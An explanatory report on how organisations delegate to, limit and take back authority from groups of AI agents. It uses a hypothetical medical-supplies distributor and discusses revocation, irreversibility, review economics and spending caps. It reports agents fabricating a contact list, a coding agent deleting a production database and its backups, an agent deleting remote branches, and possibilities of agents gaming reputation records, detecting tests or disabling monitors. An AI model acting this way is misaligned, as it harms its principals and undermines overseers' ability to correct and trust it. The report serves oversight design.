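# Which decisions to keep from groups of AI agents, and how to keep delegated authority revocable

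## What it means to delegate to a group of AI agents and take the authority back

An AI agent is software that works through a task in several steps and acts on other computer systems along the way, for example by checking stock, sending an email or placing an order. Some organisations now run agents in groups. One agent splits a job into parts and others do the parts, with some starting further agents to do some of their work. An agent collective is a group like this that acts under authority from one person or organisation, called its principal.

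Businesses are used to giving people authority and taking it back. When a company dismisses a purchasing employee, it collects the office keys, cancels the payment card and tells the suppliers. An AI agent's permission to act depends on digital keys, which software can copy and pass along, and on instructions that other companies' computers have already accepted. Telling one agent to stop may leave most of those keys and instructions in effect.

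### Agents, orchestrators and credentials

Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes how these agents work in a repeating loop. The model produces a plan, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action such as a database query, and the result goes back to the model as new input. (A "plan" here means text that would count as planning if a person had written it, whatever happens inside the model.) Two or more agents form a multi-agent system once they can affect what each other does or knows. A shared file is enough, even if the agents never exchange a message.

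Commercial coding tools already use the arrangement that matters most here, in which an orchestrator splits a task and assigns the parts to sub-agents that it starts for the purpose. Each sub-agent needs instructions, and to act on an outside system it also needs a credential, a key or token that proves to that system that the agent may act. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation therefore assigns authority and responsibility as well as work. On this account, an agent that passes on a task should never pass on its full set of permissions, but should issue a smaller set that covers only what the sub-task requires.

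An agent's delegated authority, meaning what it has permission to do for the principal, can easily differ from its ability, meaning what it can get done with its model, software and connections. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action or let a simple one run unattended. The essay grades agents by how involved the user is, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver down to observer. Its definition of a user includes other AI agents, so in a collective where every sub-agent waits for its user's approval, the approver may well be the orchestrator, and it is possible that no person has approved anything.

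### One purchase order

A hypothetical distributor of medical supplies has given purchasing, pricing and delivery planning to a group of one orchestrator, 12 agents that run all the time, and up to 60 sub-agents that each exist for a single job. The business earns a margin of $200,000 a day.

The purchasing manager has given the orchestrator permission to restock consumables from approved suppliers, at up to $50,000 an order. Companies can already set similar limits on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for business software. They can give purchasing agents a budget, a list of permitted product categories and rules that send certain purchases to a person, according to UA.News' *Amazon launches AI procurement agents in AWS Marketplace*.

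One morning the stock of examination gloves runs low. The orchestrator starts a sub-agent to buy 2,000 cartons at $18 each, a total of $36,000. It gives the sub-agent a credential that can only be used to buy gloves from one supplier and expires after two hours. At 10.40 the sub-agent places the order. The supplier's system checks the credential, accepts the order, reserves the cartons and adds a job to the warehouse queue. The system will charge the distributor's account when the lorry leaves.

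| | Can do in practice | May do for the distributor | May pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | Use all of the company's purchasing systems | Sign supply contracts, approve suppliers, set limits | Any part of this, to staff or agents |
| Orchestrator | Read stock data, start agents, issue credentials | Restock consumables from approved suppliers, up to $50,000 an order | Smaller permissions, for single jobs |
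| Sub-agent | Fill in an order form for anything in the supplier's catalogue | Order gloves from one supplier, up to $36,000, for two hours | Nothing |
| Supplier | Ship goods and charge the account it has on file | Ship this order and charge $36,000 on dispatch | The delivery, to a carrier |

The sub-agent's row shows that it is able to do much more than it has authority to do. It could fill in an order for ventilators, but the supplier's computer would compare the order with the credential and refuse it. If the supplier checked only the name on the account, the limit to gloves would exist only in the sub-agent's instructions, and the sub-agent could breach it by misreading them. The supplier's row shows that from 10.40 onwards another company has the power to move the distributor's money, and the credential's two-hour expiry does not affect that power.

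### Four things that people call stopping

The manager wants to stop the order after learning at eleven o'clock that the manufacturer has recalled the gloves. Stopping the order could mean any of four things.

The manager can cancel the task, but cancellation is a request, and the reply confirms only that some system received it or tried to act on it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that MCP and A2A, two protocols agents use to access tools and exchange tasks, define cancellation as a cooperative request. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) measured the stop controls in several agent frameworks and found that cancellations and timeouts can leave work running.

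Or the company's engineers can end the sub-agent's process, which is the program running it. They then know that one program on one machine has stopped, but the job in the supplier's warehouse queue is on a different machine and may still run. If they end the orchestrator's process, its sub-agents may also carry on unless the shutdown signal reaches them too.

Revocation withdraws the authority itself and is complete only when no action can still go through under that authority. Invalidating the sub-agent's token prevents new orders but does not stop the order for gloves, because the supplier checked the token at 10.40 and has no reason to check it again. Zhu and Wang list queue records, timers, reservations, retries and credentials derived from the original one as things that can carry authority beyond the program that first held it. In their counterexample, a controller receives confirmation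 of a successful cancellation, revokes the token and detects that the process has exited, but a queued message still turns a reservation into a real effect. For the gloves, revocation is complete once the supplier's system will no longer convert the reservation into a shipment.

If the lorry has left and the charge has gone through, the order has passed its commit point, the moment after which the agent's side can no longer withdraw it. Revoking the orchestrator's permission won't undo the order's effect. Sending back the gloves and recovering the money takes a new transaction, which needs the supplier's consent. Even a full refund leaves the orchestrator's permission unchanged, so the next morning, with glove stock still low, the orchestrator may order the same recalled gloves again.

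### Three ways of losing control

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish actions that cannot be undone, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an external email, from reversible ones, such as drafting the email or flagging the database entry. A single human buyer also makes irreversible mistakes, but slowly enough for a colleague to notice. Agents work much faster, and Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a group of them before a person can step in.

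Shared errors make this worse, because all copies of an agent have the same flaws. The usual remedy of having a second agent check the first is weaker than it sounds. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using different models does not guarantee that their errors will be independent either. Reid and colleagues also describe an episode from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share a workspace. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, asked to find the list, created an empty file named as if it were the list, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.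 This only wasted time, but in the distributor's collective, a mistaken belief that stock was short could lead to dozens of orders.

People can also lose control when copying and long chains of delegation cause authority to multiply or outlast its grant. Each new sub-agent is one more holder of a credential, and a limit on each order does little to restrain the total. If 60 sub-agents each placed one order the size of the glove order, they would spend $2.16 million without any of them exceeding its permission. Authority can also spread sideways when an agent that isn't allowed to buy asks one that is. The second agent may assume the request is authorized, since developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind a prompt. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

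Long chains of delegation put more distance between the principal and the act. When agent A delegates to B and B to C, A often can't observe C directly and has to rely on B's report of C's work. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. If every agent in the chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass all the way down uncorrected. They propose adding friction by having agents query an ambiguous request or refer it to a person. This sacrifices some of the speed for which the company bought the agents, and a firm seems unlikely to accept the delay on every glove order. The deterrents that keep human delegates within their mandate also don't work on a temporary sub-agent, because it has no job to lose.

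Even without an irreversible act or a stray credential, the principal may also keep every formal right but no longer be able to afford to use them. If the distributor has no staff or older software able to take over, stopping the agents costs it up to $200,000 in margin a day until the work resumes. This loss is the exit cost. It rises when the agents work at a speed and volume that the remaining staff couldn't match by hand, and Reid and colleagues add that people who only oversee a system may in time lose the skills needed to judge its output. Shared errors also contribute, because if the fault lies in the model that all the agents use, no sound agents can take over and the principal can only stop all of them or none.

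### How far delegation had gone by 2026

The distributor is ahead of most real companies. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of Australian and other industry representatives, judged in mid-2026 that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare outside coding. Companies had several agents but had seldom connected them across business functions. A Deloitte survey of 501 executives, reported by Inc. Russia, suggests somewhat more coordination. About 15% described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, and 42% were testing a small number. The two findings need not conflict, because executives may define coordination more loosely than researchers do.

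AI developers are much further along. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* (September 2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, and roughly 50 cases a week went to people. These are the company's own figures and don't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed, but they suggest how small a share of the activity people can look at directly.

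Anthropic's customers used agents in less risky ways in early 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single action an agent took through a piece of software. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. These percentages are rough because Claude classified each call in isolation, without seeing the customers' wider systems. The drop in human involvement from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex is more informative than the overall percentages.

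In purchasing, the distributor's own line of work, few companies have fully defined when AI may act alone and when a person must approve. In a Gartner survey of chief procurement officers at organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue, 18% had done so, the lowest score among the seven preparations in the survey, according to MH&L News' *AI Not Reducing Purchasing Cost for Supply Chain*.

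## How to decide which powers stay with humans

A reserved power is a decision that agents may prepare but only people may take. The distributor's agents could find a new glove manufacturer, compare its prices and draft a supply contract, but the purchasing manager would decide whether to sign. This requires the company to separate permission to advise from permission to act. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and point out that controlling which data an agent can read does not control what it does.

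AI developers have delegated further than most companies, but they have not made clear which decisions they will keep. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic was considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but had not named the decisions. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Its own candidates for decisions that humans should keep include approving an expensive training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, retiring a model, and weakening the oversight of agents. A wrong decision in any of these cases could have effects that are severe or hard to reverse. Writers on delegation disagree about whether that is reason enough to keep a decision permanently, or whether agents could become competent enough for a company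 to delegate it.

### Powers that are never delegated

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take one of the strictest positions in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, concluding that nobody should build a fully autonomous agent. They rank agents on five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which functions to run, and then whether to keep going. At the top, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond constraints that people set in advance.

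Mitchell and colleagues reached this conclusion by reviewing product descriptions, industry surveys and earlier research to see how greater autonomy affects 14 values. It can help or harm some of them, such as efficiency. It mostly worsens safety, security and privacy, partly because steps that look harmless one at a time can combine into something harmful when nobody checks each one. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Some researchers reply that a fully autonomous general intelligence might help with climate change or hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such a system.

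This argument is about a type of system and rests on a reading of the literature, without any measured rates of harm. It doesn't help the distributor much, because none of its agents needs to write code outside its constraints, but several could commit the company to a ruinous contract. Coding agents also routinely write and run code, usually inside restricted environments, so a ban of this kind depends heavily on how well the restrictions hold.

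The broader human-control principle, one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, holds that people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked several experts what this would mean in practice. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, found it hard to see what would violate the principle, since people have in some sense delegated anything that an AI system decides. He took it to mean that people should decide which decisions the machine makes, but need not make every decision themselves. For example, the operator of a walking robot is content not to choose where each foot lands. The principle therefore reserves no particular decision for humans except, arguably, the choice of which decisions to delegate.

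Software engineers have written stricter rules. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a paper on software requirements, lists conditions that rule out an agent whatever its advantages, including irreversible or high-stakes actions and outcomes that nobody can verify. A company can still use a language model for such work inside a fixed sequence of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule as a formula, which requires an agent to refer an action to a person if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, so even an agent that is 99.9999% sure of itself must ask before it sends an email, because sending an email is irreversible.

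### Authority that follows the task and the record

Tomašev and colleagues would vary which powers stay with humans according to the task. Of the task characteristics they use, the most relevant here are criticality (how bad the consequences of failure are), reversibility, and verifiability (how easily someone can check the result). An agent doing routine, reversible work can hold a standing permission. In healthcare or critical infrastructure, it would receive permission only for the task at hand and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. If nobody can check a task's result with reasonable effort, they would split the task into smaller parts until someone can check each one.

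The boundary then moves with an agent's past performance. A new agent starts with compulsory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while an agent with a good reputation works with little intervention. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could cheat by accepting only easy jobs to build up a good record. The distributor's sub-agents don't choose their jobs, but their records can be distorted in the same way by accident. Ten thousand correct orders for gloves are weak evidence about how an agent would handle a contract for ventilators. Tomašev and colleagues also keep an element of the fixed list, since they call for checks on some classes of task, such as financial transactions, that agents cannot skip to save time.

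Another way to extend authority is to gradually raise the number of actions an agent may take before it has to stop. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) argues that single actions are usually harmless and that the danger lies in long sequences of them. In the simplest version of his proposal, if experience has shown that any sequence of up to 99 actions carries very low risk, an agent may take 100. Each increase depends on a good record at a slightly lower limit. Osogami is concerned with human extinction, where a regulator cannot learn from failures, but a company could raise limits on spending or the number of sub-agents in the same way.

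*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) makes the disagreement with the fixed rules precise. It points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of each action, and it calls the set of actions that an agent may take alone its delegation envelope. An action falls inside the envelope if it is likely enough to satisfy four kinds of condition (semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional). The minimum probability, α(R), depends on the action's severity, R, and never falls as severity rises. A fixed list is the special case in which no probability is high enough for some actions, so anyone who wants such a list has to explain why.

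### When human review pays for itself

Opponents of fixed lists can point out that human control has its own drawbacks and dangers. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) give the example of a driverless car that has to avoid a collision before anyone could consult a person. They add that putting a capable agent wholly under human control doesn't make the world safer if the person in control has bad intentions. In Conn's article, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says that people are too slow to control algorithmic trading and are content to leave decisions to machines as long as the decisions are good. These points don't establish that fixed lists do more harm than good, and Chai and Railton stress that greater autonomy is uncertain and risky. But the argument that human control has drawbacks is easy to make once agents make fewer errors than people.

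Suppose agents get a certain kind of decision wrong at a rate p, each error costs an amount L, and a reviewer catches a share c of the errors. Each review then saves p × L × c on average, so it is worthwhile if this exceeds k, the cost of the review. For example, suppose an error costs $5 million, a reviewer catches half of the errors, and a review costs $20. If the agents are wrong 0.1% of the time, a review saves $2,500 on average, far more than it costs. If they are wrong 0.0001% of the time, it saves only $2.50, so the company loses an average of $17.50 on each review.

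The break-even error rate is k ÷ (L × c). For the $5 million decision it is 0.0008%, or one error in 125,000. For the $36,000 glove order, with the same reviewer, it is 0.11%, or one in 900. If the conditions are a fair test of whether an action is right, subtracting the break-even rate from 100% gives a value for the threshold α in the delegation envelope. An agent may then act alone on the glove order if it is at least 99.89% likely to be right, and on the larger decision if it is at least 99.9992% likely to be right. The threshold rises toward 100% as the loss grows but never reaches it.

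Irreversibility enters the calculation through L. If the supplier takes back unwanted gloves for a $1,000 fee, a mistaken order loses $1,000. If the sale is final and nobody else wants the gloves, it loses $36,000. That is a good reason to review final sales for longer, but any loss that the company can put a figure on has an error rate low enough to make review a waste. Irreversibility alone therefore cannot justify a list that holds however competent the agents become. It can also put trivial actions on the list. If an email can do at most $40 of harm, a $20 review that catches half of the errors only breaks even when the agent is wrong every time. (Extinction, which worries Osogami, is different, because multiplying it by a small probability may not give a figure that anyone should act on.)

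The common rule that people should step aside once agents err less than they do applies when a person makes the decision instead of the agent, because the two error rates are then what matter. A person who is wrong 0.1% of the time loses an average of $5,000 on each $5 million decision, against $5 for an agent that is wrong 0.0001% of the time. If the person can only veto the agent's proposals, a fallible reviewer can still help, provided that the reviewer's mistakes differ from the agent's. The veto does add the cost of wrongly blocking good decisions. If the reviewer blocks 1% of sound orders and each delay costs $500, wrongful blocks add about $5 per review, bringing the full cost of a review to about $25.

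The main drawback of keeping a decision with people can be delay. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that around 80% of the time in Claude sessions is spent waiting for human input. As agents take over the other steps in a process, each step that people keep takes up a larger share of the total time, so the pressure to delegate it grows. That pressure is why a company might delegate a decision before it has the evidence to justify doing so.

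### Whether anything belongs on the list regardless of competence

Four arguments might succeed where the one from irreversibility fails. One is that a record can't rule out rare failures. An agent that fails at rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n independent trials without a failure. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, so after n clean trials a company can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3/n. To get below the break-even rate for glove orders, it needs about 2,700 clean orders, which a busy distributor might collect in weeks. For $5 million supply contracts, it would need 3,750 clean contracts even if a proper review cost $2,000 instead of $20, and at ten contracts a year that would take 375 years.

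The best reply is that people have no such record either. A manager who signed ten of these contracts a year for 30 years without a mistake would have shown only that her error rate was probably below 1%. The 3/n figure is also an upper limit, and someone who began with no view about the error rate would expect it to be about a third of that limit. Agents, unlike managers, can also practise on a million simulated contracts. But an agent may recognise that a simulation is a test. Osogami notes that it could behave well until a certain date, and Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that developers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The record also has to start again with each new version of the model.

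The argument is stronger in practice than its logic suggests, because the decisions with the thinnest records are also the rarest, which keeps the total cost of review low. Reviewing ten contracts a year at $2,000 each costs $20,000, a small price for protection against a failure rate that nobody can measure. A company doesn't have this advantage where decisions are both very large and very frequent, as in financial trading. Even for the contracts, the argument supports review only until better evidence arrives, which might one day come from inspecting the models themselves.

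Shared errors make the record even weaker evidence. If 60 sub-agents run the same model on similar orders, their 60 successes may provide little more evidence than one independent trial. An AI reviewer with the same flaws also lowers c, the share of errors caught. Shared errors can also cause many losses at once. This doesn't change the average loss per order, but a company that could absorb 60 bad orders over several years might not survive 60 in one morning.

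People also make the same mistakes as each other, especially when they have the same training and look at the same stock report. A cap on total daily spending would also stop the 60 orders, and it would cost far less than having a person read each one. So this is a reason to limit totals and use reviewers who differ from the agents, such as people, but it doesn't show that any particular decision should be left only to a person.

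The case for a permanent list is much stronger for acts that remove the means of correcting later mistakes. Suppose the distributor places 300 orders a day, each of which could lose $20,000, with an error rate of 0.1% and a monitor that catches half of the errors. The monitor saves $3,000 a day. If an agent wrongly switches it off, the company loses that amount every day until somebody notices, which is harder without the monitor. Losing evidence is worse, because the company knows the agents' error rate only from its logs, checks and returns. Without them it can't tell whether the agents are still as competent as they were when it decided to trust them, so their past competence is a poor reason for letting them remove the checks. Creating new agents with the same authority, or expanding the authority of existing ones, raises the same problem.

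People should keep decisions to weaken oversight, even if a very competent agent would be a better judge of when monitoring is excessive, and even though people also remove safeguards, often because they are in a hurry. Such decisions might come up a few times a year, and the agent can still make its case to the person who decides, so keeping them with people adds very little work. A stronger objection is that an agent waiting for permission to tighten controls in an emergency could do harm. The list should therefore let agents narrow their own authority or add a check, but let only people widen that authority or remove a check.

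The fourth argument is that certain decisions need an accountable person. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that without human control it may be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong, though he didn't think every decision needs human control. Tomašev and colleagues expect the problem to grow as delegation chains get longer. They propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. The first option needs a person or company to accept that liability on the agent's behalf.

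One reply is that a person can be accountable for a rule without approving each act under it. The purchasing manager answers for the glove orders because she set the $50,000 limit. Putting her name on every order could make matters worse. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation where a person with no real control is there to absorb the blame. For ordinary purchasing, this reply seems right.

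Error rates are a weaker guide where people disagree about what counts as an error. If ventilators run short, the distributor has to decide which hospitals go without. It could favour the largest customers, the sickest patients or whoever ordered first, and no error rate can show which is right. Tomašev and colleagues say that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify what is valuable. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, found that participants separated the question of how much work an agent should do from the question of who should keep authority over consequential decisions. They also valued taking part in some activities for its own sake. These preferences suggest that fewer errors would not be enough for the people affected, though they don't prove that a hospital has a right to a human decision. They also suggest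 that someone at the distributor should at least choose the allocation rule and be ready to defend it.

### The value of waiting

Economists give another reason to be cautious about irreversible decisions. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about the development of natural areas, and Claude Henry, writing about investment, separately showed that comparing average gains with average losses makes people too ready to act irreversibly when they could learn more by waiting. The comparison leaves out option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open.

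Suppose the distributor is considering giving all its buying decisions to the agents and closing its buying desk, which it could not rebuild. There is a 90% chance that the agents are sound and the company gains $1 million, and a 10% chance that they have a serious flaw and it loses $5 million. Closing the desk now would gain $400,000 on average, which is better than never closing it. But if the company could first run the agents alongside the desk for a year, at a cost of $100,000, and find out whether they are sound, it would close the desk only if they were. Its average gain would then be $800,000, which is $400,000 more than if it acted now. If the trial exposed only half of the flawed systems, waiting would still be better by $150,000.

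The trial is worth running only while its result could change the decision. Once the chance of a serious flaw falls below 2%, even a perfect trial costs more than it saves. If the company would learn nothing by waiting, waiting has no value at any probability. So option value supports a delay with a purpose and an end date, but it can't by itself justify a permanent list of powers kept with humans. It also applies more to handing over authority than to individual acts. A mistaken order for gloves may be final, but the company can withdraw the authority behind it the same day. Withdrawing any authority becomes much harder once the company closes the desk.

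### Two lists that people already keep

People have long kept some decisions from delegates who were competent to make them. US federal law recognises "inherently governmental functions", which are so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform them. Examples in the procurement rules include commanding military forces, conducting foreign relations, setting an agency's policy and awarding contracts. An official must award the contract even though a contractor may well know the market better. Under a 2011 policy letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, contractors may develop options or carry out a decision if officials can override them, but their work must not be so extensive that it pre-empts the officials' judgement. The letter also directs agencies to keep enough capable staff to stay in control of critical work.

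Company boards keep a similar list. The Cadbury report of 1992, which shaped corporate governance in Britain, recommended that every board have a formal schedule of matters reserved for its own decision. It was to include major acquisitions and disposals, capital projects, risk management policies and "authority levels". A board can let managers spend money without seeing each invoice, but it still decides how much they may spend. This is close to Greene's reading of the human-control principle.

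Neither precedent fully applies to AI agents. Contractors and managers have interests of their own, and both lists exist partly to keep those interests out of the decisions. An AI agent may not have interests in this sense, although a misaligned one would create much the same problem. The distributor also doesn't exercise public power, so it has less need to justify itself to citizens. When boards revise their schedules, they tend to keep the same kinds of decision and raise the amounts as the company grows, which seems a sensible model for agents. Either list protects very little if the people making the reserved decisions approve whatever reaches them, as people often do with agents' proposals.

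### Sorting the distributor's decisions

The purchasing manager can sort most decisions with five questions, taken in this order.

1. Would the act widen what the agents may do, or make it harder to see, stop or correct what they do later? If so, a person takes it, however good the agents are.
2. Does the decision turn on whose interests should come first, or would someone it harms be entitled to an explanation from a person? If so, a person takes it or sets the rule for it.
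3. Would handing over the decision dismantle something that the company couldn't rebuild? If a trial could still change the answer, run the trial first.
4. How much could an error lose, counting the cost of undoing it and the chance that every copy makes the same error at once?
5. What error rate does the record of this version of the agents support, on decisions of this kind? Review pays if this rate, multiplied by the loss and by the share of errors that the reviewer would catch, exceeds the cost of the review.

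| Decision | What settles it | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a glove price by 2% | The company can change it back within the hour | Agents |
| Order gloves for $36,000 | About 2,700 clean, independent orders would bring the error rate below break-even | Agents, once they have the record |
| Sign a $5 million supply contract | A sufficient record would take centuries, and the company signs only ten a year | A person, until better evidence exists |
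| Divide scarce ventilators between hospitals | There is no agreed standard of error | A person, or agents under a rule that a person has set |
| Close the buying desk | The company couldn't rebuild it, and a trial year would be informative | A person, after the trial |
| Raise the orchestrator's $50,000 limit | It widens the agents' authority | A person, always |
| Switch off the monitor or delete its logs | It removes the means of correction | A person, always |

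Only the decisions in the last two rows stay with humans however competent the agents become. The manager keeps the supply contract because evidence is missing, and should set a date to reconsider it. Some actions will fit more than one row. A cheap order that uses up the last of the budget for outside audits is a purchase, but it also weakens the company's ability to check its agents. The manager should therefore also decide which row each action belongs in, though the orchestrator can suggest where to put a new kind of decision.

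## Irreversible actions and large spending: limits and human approval

Software can enforce a limit of $50,000 an order, but it can't enforce a rule against irreversible actions until someone specifies which actions are irreversible. Whether an action is irreversible can also change during the day. The distributor could withdraw its $36,000 glove order only until the lorry left.

### Working out what is irreversible

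The purchasing manager can classify an action by finding its commit point, such as when the lorry leaves. She then asks who could undo the effect after that, how much it would cost and how long they would have to do it.

| Action | Commit point | Who could undo it afterwards | Cost and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a glove price by 2% | A customer orders at the new price | The distributor, for later orders | The discount on orders already taken; no deadline |
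| Order gloves for $36,000 | The lorry leaves the supplier's warehouse | The supplier, if it agrees | A $1,000 return fee, within 14 days |
| Pay a new supplier's bank account | The bank releases the money | The recipient, if it agrees | Possibly the whole payment; often only hours |
| Email hospitals about a recall | The mail server sends the message | Nobody, though a correction may help | Whatever the hospitals do before they read the correction |
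| Delete the stock records | The storage provider erases the last copy | Nobody | Weeks of counting stock by hand |

Another company's willingness to undo an action is a weak reason to call the action reversible. A supplier that takes back one order of gloves as a favour may refuse to take back 60 orders in a morning, which is when the distributor would most need it to agree.

The manager also has to compare the deadline for recovery with the time it takes to notice a mistake. Suppose a storage provider keeps deleted files for 48 hours and an agent deletes the stock records at six on a Friday evening. The last copy disappears at six on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

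A usable rule would therefore treat an action as reversible only if the company can undo it without anyone else's consent, for less than a set sum, and can still do so after the time it normally takes to notice a mistake. The price cut would count as reversible. So would the glove order until the lorry leaves, provided that someone checks it before then. Any action that nobody has classified would count as irreversible.

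The agents shouldn't classify actions as reversible or irreversible, because they can get this wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automated check on the company's coding agent, gives the examples of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's work for its own. Actions that are safe separately can also cause permanent loss together. Deleting the stock database is reversible while a backup exists, and deleting that backup is harmless while the database exists. If two sub-agents do one each, the records are gone, so the rule has to depend on what remains after the action as well as the type of action.

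The classification is also useful after a failure. Tomašev and colleagues would let software automatically reassign a failed task if its effects are reversible. If the effects are irreversible and the task is critical, they would stop the work or call a person.

### Making more actions reversible

Delay is often the easiest safeguard. If the distributor's system holds routine orders until four in the afternoon, the manager who learns of the recall at eleven can delete the glove order before it reaches the supplier. An order that can't wait until four goes to a person instead. The delay only helps if a person or monitoring software checks the held orders before the system sends them.

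Drafts work the same way for messages. An agent can write the recall email and put it in an outbox, where it has no outside effect until a person sends it.

Payments are harder to take back, so the company can put the money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the buyer confirms that the goods are right. Tomašev and colleagues propose a version for work that agents do for each other. The work counts as successful, and the seller gets the money, unless the buyer posts a bond and challenges the work within a set period. For gloves, that period would have to be long enough for someone to open the cartons. If an error comes to light later, their scheme lowers the seller's reputation but doesn't require a refund. The supplier also has to agree to escrow, and one that sells cheap consumables may not think it's worth the trouble.

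A backup makes a deletion reversible only if the credential that can delete the original can't also delete the backup, and if someone has checked that the backup restores. Backups can't undo an agent's sending data to other companies.

### Two cases of deleted data

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had no such separation. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing changes. It used a credential with far wider authority than its task needed, and a single call to Railway, the company that hosted the data, deleted the storage volume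 without requiring confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, and the newest remaining copy was months old.

Railway already had a rule that would have prevented this, but it didn't cover deletions sent by software. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that those took effect at once, while customers who deleted a volume through the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. A week after the incident, Railway announced in *Undoable deletes* (2026) that the 48 hours now applied to both.

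Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine reports hours of disruption and says the company could not fully recover data from the past few months. Abdelwahab says Railway recovered the database and the customer has all its data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports a recovery. Techzine may be describing the situation before Railway's engineers recovered the data.

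PocketOS could not have counted on that success. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a different volume deleted 11 days earlier, a Railway employee tells the customer that this kind of deletion is immediate and permanent. Under the rule above, PocketOS's deletion therefore counts as irreversible, even though someone was later able to undo it.

A delay on every deletion, or backups that the credential couldn't reach, would have made the mistake reversible. An approval gate, where software holds an action until a person approves or rejects it, would have prevented the mistake only if the person had read the request properly. The delay is more robust because it leaves time to notice the damage even if nobody was paying attention at first.

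In the second case, from Anthropic's log of its own agents' mistakes, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work on a shared code server. In an example Anthropic adapted from the incident, a user had asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only the copies on the user's own machine. Anthropic doesn't say how much work was lost. Requiring a request to name any irreversible action it authorizes would have prevented the deletion. Anthropic's automated check now applies such a rule, so a vague request to tidy up does not authorize a mass deletion.

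### Limits that bind the whole group

A limit on the size of each order doesn't cap total spending when there are many agents, though it looks easier to write than a rule about reversibility. Suppose the manager requires approval for any order above $5,000, a tenth of the orchestrator's earlier limit, while the agents are still building up a record. Sixty sub-agents that each place ten orders a day can still spend $3 million a day (60 × 10 × $5,000) without approval, which is 15 times the company's daily margin.

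Giving each sub-agent a smaller spending limit than the orchestrator's doesn't cap what the group can spend. If an orchestrator with a $50,000 limit gives 60 sub-agents $5,000 each, together they can commit $300,000 in one round of orders. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that the contents of a standard access token stay fixed after it is issued. A sub-agent's token therefore can't reflect what the other 59 have spent since. Their framework checks authority again at each request, which a group limit requires.

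The distributor could do this with a shared budget, kept in a single ledger that all 73 agents draw on. If $40,000 were left for the day and two sub-agents checked the balance without reserving money, both could see enough for a $36,000 order and together spend $72,000. To prevent this, the ledger has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step. The second sub-agent then finds only $4,000 and can't place its order. If a sub-agent crashes after reserving money, the ledger should keep the reservation until the supplier confirms that no order exists, because the order may have gone through before the crash.

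A budget of $600,000 a day would stop the 600 small orders after the 120th. The company's bank or payment provider should also refuse any charge without a matching reservation, because otherwise agents could exceed the budget by not checking it.

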